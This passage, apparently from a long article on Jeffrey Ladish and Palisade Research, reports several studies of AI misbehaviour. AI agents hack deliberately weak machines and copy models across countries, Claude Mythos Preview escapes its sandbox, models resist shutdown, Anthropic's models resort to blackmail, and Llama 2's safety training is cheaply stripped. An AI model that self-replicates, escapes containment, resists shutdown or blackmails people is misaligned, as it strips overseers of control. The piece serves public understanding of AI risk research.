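The rise from 6% to 81% took about a year, but both figures are for Anthropic models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did much worse. The result for the smaller Qwen model may be as important as the record. Qwen is a family of Chinese models with public weights, and this one copied itself in a third of attempts while running on a single specialised chip. Its developer cannot stop people from using copies they have already downloaded.

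The researchers had the Claude and GPT models install Qwen instead of copying themselves, because the models' developers keep the weights on their own servers, out of the agents' reach. To copy itself, Claude would first have to steal its weights from Anthropic, which has the defences that Ladish spent years urging AI companies to build. He thought this would be significantly harder and that models probably couldn't do it yet. The substitution also makes a long chain of copies less likely than the 81% figure suggests, because if Claude installs Qwen on a computer, Qwen has to break into the next one.

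On the test machines, copies of Qwen could go on to make further copies. In one run, Qwen spread from the United States to Canada, Finland and India, leaving a working copy in each country, and each successful step took about 50 minutes, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. Palisade also published a simulator that applies the measured speeds and success rates to an unlimited supply of equally vulnerable machines, where Opus produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours. Palisade presents this figure as an upper limit, not a forecast.

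The main reason for caution is that the targets were weak. Palisade built the machines with known flaws for the agents to find, and Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) noted that real networks often have monitoring and other protections that these machines lacked. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, told The Guardian that test environments like these were often "like soft jelly". Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes him as saying the research was still valuable, but the outcome might look far less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring.

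Palisade conceded most of this, acknowledging that the agents were attacking known targets and that hardened defences would stop most attempts immediately. But it argued that such barriers won't last, because AI agents are quickly getting better at hacking. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was already finding thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in real software. AI can also help defenders find and fix flaws, and Palisade left open which side would gain more.

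Ladish went further when he told The Guardian that the world was "rapidly approaching" the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. The experiment is good evidence for part of that claim, because it showed that one agent can now carry out every step on a weakly defended machine, which the previous year's models rarely managed. But none of the targets had serious defences, so the success rates do not measure how close agents were to spreading through well-defended networks.

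A runaway agent would also need suitable hardware. Most computers lack a chip that can run a capable model, and some readers of the study concluded that there was nothing to worry about. Ladish answered that millions of suitable chips exist and that the agent would have to find them, which he thought was manageable. The experiment did not test whether an agent could do this. He wanted cloud companies to monitor their machines more closely and to know who is renting them, partly because human hackers want the same chips.

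Outside experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more concerned about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar attacks than about an AI escaping by itself. In its appeal five months before the study, Palisade had likewise warned that people might deliberately use open models to spread malicious software before any AI system escaped from a laboratory.

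## Advising governments and speaking to the public

Ladish wants Palisade's experiments to reach people who will never read a research paper. He told Filan in 2024 that officials and the public often don't know basic facts that AI researchers take for granted, and his main example was the Llama 2 work. People outside the field were alarmed that Palisade could remove the model's safety training, and by how little it cost. Ladish had predicted this reaction but was still surprised by it. He said he kept assuming that other people knew what his friends knew.

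Ladish's remedy is for Palisade to show what an AI system can do now, compare it with the previous generation, and give its best guess about the next. Someone who has watched a system deceive a person can then ask what it would mean if the system became ten times better at deception. From there, Ladish wanted to discuss how AI systems might gain power over people and which abilities they still lacked.

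Filan asked whether this adds much for someone who already uses ChatGPT or Claude regularly. Ladish conceded that "at some level" it doesn't, and said he encourages people to use the models for this reason. But he argued that a chatbot gives little idea of what a model can do with other tools, such as software that clones a voice and phones a target. He also thought these combinations gave a preview of later models, which might do with a single instruction what now takes a lot of custom software. He had little evidence for this. Palisade's Taskrabbit system used a browser extension in which GPT-4 filled in website forms, and he expected the older GPT-3.5 to do much worse, but hadn't tested it.

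### The Schumer forum

The Llama 2 result probably reached its most prominent audience on 13 September 2023, at a closed meeting on AI held by Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. More than two-thirds of the Senate attended, along with the heads of the largest technology companies. Ladish told Filan that one of the speakers, Tristan Harris, mentioned Palisade's work to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Harris co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful uses of technology.

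A Washington Post report carried by the Press Herald independently describes the exchange, citing two people familiar with the meeting. Harris said that his team had needed $800 and a few hours to strip the safety controls from Llama 2, and that the model then gave instructions for developing a biological weapon. Zuckerberg retorted that anyone could find that information on the internet. The Center for Humane Technology's *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023) also says that Harris and a colleague criticised Meta's model in front of Zuckerberg.

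Only Ladish connects the exchange with Palisade. The Post refers to Harris's own team, and Harris's figure of $800 is four times the cost that Palisade published seven weeks later. Harris may have used an early estimate, or had his own engineers repeat the work. Ladish's version is still plausible, because the project had begun that summer and one of the questions Palisade used to test its altered model was about making anthrax.

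It is also unclear how the senators reacted. Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims Left Capitol Hill Attendees*, a partly machine-written summary of a Politico report, reports that attendees burst into laughter after Zuckerberg found the same information with a Google search. The Post mentions neither the search nor the laughter.

Ladish accepted Zuckerberg's point, telling Filan, "Yep, that's true, but can we talk about future systems?" He thought people were focused on what models could do at the time, when they needed to decide where the limits should be for later ones. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, similarly told reporters at the forum that it was fine to release some models openly, but that companies might not want to release some future ones. In *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*, Zuckerberg (2023) agreed that Congress should support both innovation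 and safeguards, but he also defended open release as a way to give more people access to the technology.

Harris made Palisade's finding easier to rebut by tying it to a claim about biological weapons. The finding holds whether or not the model knows anything dangerous, so Zuckerberg could answer that claim without disputing the finding.

The exchange also didn't show a trend over time, but Palisade's later work partly did. In July 2024, Palisade Research reported that it had removed the safety training from a small version of Llama 3 in one minute and from a large one in 30 minutes, using a single chip. That December it did much the same to GPT-4o, whose weights are not public.

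Palisade's evidence on biology was more mixed. In a 2025 study with RAND, it found that extra training on biology texts was unlikely to make a model a better laboratory assistant, but that training on specific tasks, or letting the model compute for longer before answering, probably would. Ladish was right that safeguards would stay easy to remove, but that doesn't settle the harder question of how much an altered model would help someone make a weapon.

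### Advice to governments

Ladish says he has "helped advise the White House, Department of Defense, and other areas of government" on AI and emerging technologies. This comes from a first-person biography on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on ambitious technologies. The Singapore Conference on AI repeats the claim in its biography of him, and Palisade's staff page adds congressional offices to the list. Ladish is probably the source of all three versions, and none of them includes dates, officials' names or what he recommended. Some of the advice may have been about biotechnology, since "emerging technologies" is a broad term.

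Ladish told Filan in an interview that friends had shown the Llama 2 result to people in Congress and the White House, so he may not have been at those meetings himself. Many congressional staff turned out to understand the issue already, and he thought they could explain it to others.

Ladish and his team went to Washington about a year and a half before his May 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, or around the end of 2024. In briefings, they told staff in Congress and the administration that AI agents able to hack on their own, at scale, were coming. They cited the programming skills of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 as evidence. Ladish also mentioned the large improvement from o1 to o3.

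Ladish had applied his method to a forecast, and by his account the forecast was good. By the time of the interview, leading models were very good at hacking and openly available ones were improving quickly, though progress was even faster than he had expected. In a test, Claude Mythos Preview had broken out of the restricted environment Anthropic ran it in and emailed one of the company's researchers. Ladish had thought that was a couple of years away.

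In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) announced a plan to make leading AI developers and cloud companies report to the US government. Palisade Research's clearest contribution to policy is the written comments it sent on this plan in October, in the organisation's name rather than Ladish's.

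Palisade wanted employees to have a protected, ideally anonymous, way to tell the bureau about safety problems or misleading company reports. The bureau would also interview employees from several teams every quarter. Companies would have to forecast when they or their competitors would build models with certain dangerous abilities, such as giving substantial help with biological weapons or evading human control. They would also provide a short summary for non-technical readers, and would have five days to report any sudden advance that posed an imminent security risk.

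The forecasts and summaries would have given officials much of what Ladish hopes demonstrations will give the public. But the proposals dealt only with information and would not have stopped a company from building anything. They probably had little effect, because President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting plan in January 2025.

Ladish also took part in the Singapore Conference on AI in April 2025, which led to the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. An index of computer science papers lists a survey of research priorities among his works, which is probably this document. The *Consensus* has many authors, so it is weak evidence of his own views.

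### From red lines to a deal with China

Ladish's proposals went much further than Palisade's comment. In 2024 he summed up existing AI governance as "we'll keep an eye on it. And you can't do crimes." He wanted the government to decide in advance at what point it would require developers to work differently.

He proposed bringing the best experts together to agree on these red lines and explain them publicly. He wanted Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, to take part, and would also have invited Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who rejects the arguments for existential risk. Ladish said he didn't like LeCun, but that the panel shouldn't consist only of people he liked.

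Ladish thought one obvious red line was AI systems being able to build a successor more than twice as good without any human help. He wanted developers to stop before reaching it, and he wanted an emergency brake in place to make stopping possible.

He would have told the panel that it was already time for drastic measures. He thought AGI might be ten years away or only two, and that even a 10% chance of its arriving in two years justified such measures. If the government shared his beliefs, he said, it would make leading developers work in very secure environments, report closely on their work, and operate "more like a nuclear weapons project" than a technology company.

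AI companies had begun to test their models for dangerous abilities and to say how they would respond if they found any. Ladish thought this was a good start but wanted much clearer limits. He also wanted tests of how well developers understand their models, because a model that was plotting against them could still pass every test of its behaviour. Researchers who study the inner workings of models told him they couldn't yet define a test of understanding. He asked them for one anyway, even a very bad one, such as a list of questions that anyone who understood a model could answer.

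By May 2026 he put most of his hope in an agreement between the United States and China. Each country would know where the other's advanced AI chips were and roughly how they were being used. The two could then agree not to pursue what he called full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over AI development entirely. He thought it would be "pretty insane" to hand over development now, but that people might be ready in five or ten years if researchers came to understand what motivates AI agents.

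His argument was partly about competition. Anthropic may fear that if it holds back, OpenAI will go ahead, and neither can solve that problem alone. Governments have a similar problem. If one country's AI agents became much better than the other's, they might take control of the other country's computers without anyone noticing. Ladish expected that possibility alone to make both countries paranoid, which gives them a reason to want a deal. Under a deal, companies could still use AI to develop products and medicines.

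In both interviews, two years apart, Ladish most wanted to prevent AI from building better AI without people. In 2024 he already said that the world would have to coordinate, but he talked mostly about what a government should require and left the details to experts. By 2026 he had a particular agreement in mind and a way to monitor it. The Cognitive Revolution's introduction describes this as the only strategy he really believes will work, though he put it more mildly, calling it "where most of my hope is".

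He thought the monitoring was technically feasible, but that it would take excellent scientists to design a system that required little trust. He did not explain how inspectors would tell forbidden self-improvement from the ordinary use of AI in research, which seems a serious gap because both could run on the same chips in the same data centre.

### Interviews and the press

Ladish considers politics and messaging the hardest part of reaching such a deal, which helps explain why he gives so many interviews. He told Filan that the discussion had to include far more people than AI researchers, including farm workers, because the decisions will affect them too. He recognized that this would be difficult when famous scientists contradict each other about the danger.

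His public talks cover more than loss of control. In *AI Threat Models, Hacking, Deception, and Manipulation*, a 2024 talk for the Foresight Institute, Ladish warned that people would use fake voices and faces to manipulate elections and markets. The DemystifySci Podcast's hosts invited him onto the episode *Machine Intelligence and the End of History* because earlier conversations about AI had left them "insufficiently concerned", and they came away more wary than ever. In June 2026 he posted that Australia's ABC had interviewed him for a 45-minute feature on the AI race, according to a copy of Palisade Research's X feed.

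In 2024 Ladish told Filan that Palisade might make some videos, and on 19 February 2026 Palisade launched a YouTube channel with a major video project. By then its research had appeared in the Wall Street Journal, on Fox News and on the BBC, and Elon Musk had called the shutdown results "concerning".

Short press quotations leave out most of Ladish's caveats. Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* uses Ladish's May 2026 warning to The Guardian about a rogue AI as a subheading. It also reports an objection from O'Reilly, who thought defenders would easily notice an AI that had to move 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy.

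Ladish was more careful in his long interview that month, where he said he was very uncertain how fast AI would improve. If it improves very suddenly, he said, rogue agents could run wild and it would probably be "game over pretty fast". If progress is gradual, they might take over poorly secured computers, but he thought people could probably keep control of well-defended systems as long as they remained better at strategy than the agents. The Guardian quotation fits the sudden case much better.

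### Whether demonstrations mislead

Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, describes Palisade's robot and self-replication experiments as "scary demos". The worry about such work is that a lay audience will remember the robot that wouldn't switch off and forget the test conditions. Ladish agrees that people misread these results. In his view, some wrongly decide that the models are afraid to die, but he is more frustrated by those who hear that the models aren't afraid and conclude that there is no problem.

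Critics also say that the researchers' prompts provoke the bad behaviour. Ladish answered with the example of a model that lies to people after someone tells it to maximise revenue. People will give such a natural instruction, and he doesn't think a model is aligned if it behaves well only until someone uses the wrong words. This is a good reason to take the behaviour seriously, but a lay audience can't tell from a demonstration how often it would happen in ordinary use.

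Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told senators at the Schumer forum that GPT-4's good results on the medical school admission test did not make it suitable for medical use. Similarly, an agent's success at breaking into deliberately weak test machines does not show that it can break into real systems. Raji also wanted lawmakers to pay more attention to AI that fails the people it is used on, whereas Palisade's demonstrations mostly draw attention to AI that is dangerous because it is so capable.

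The best example of the difficulty is Anthropic's experiments in which models resorted to blackmail. Ladish talked about them in a documentary, and he says senior people in the administration discussed them too. But he still didn't understand exactly why the models did it, and at a conference he pressed researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI for an explanation. Anthropic later traced much of the behaviour to its source in training, which Ladish called exactly the kind of work the field needs. He now thinks the models were probably acting out a persona that wanted to survive, rather than showing a consistent wish of their own. Officials who heard about the blackmail before that research had no way to tell which of these they were hearing about.
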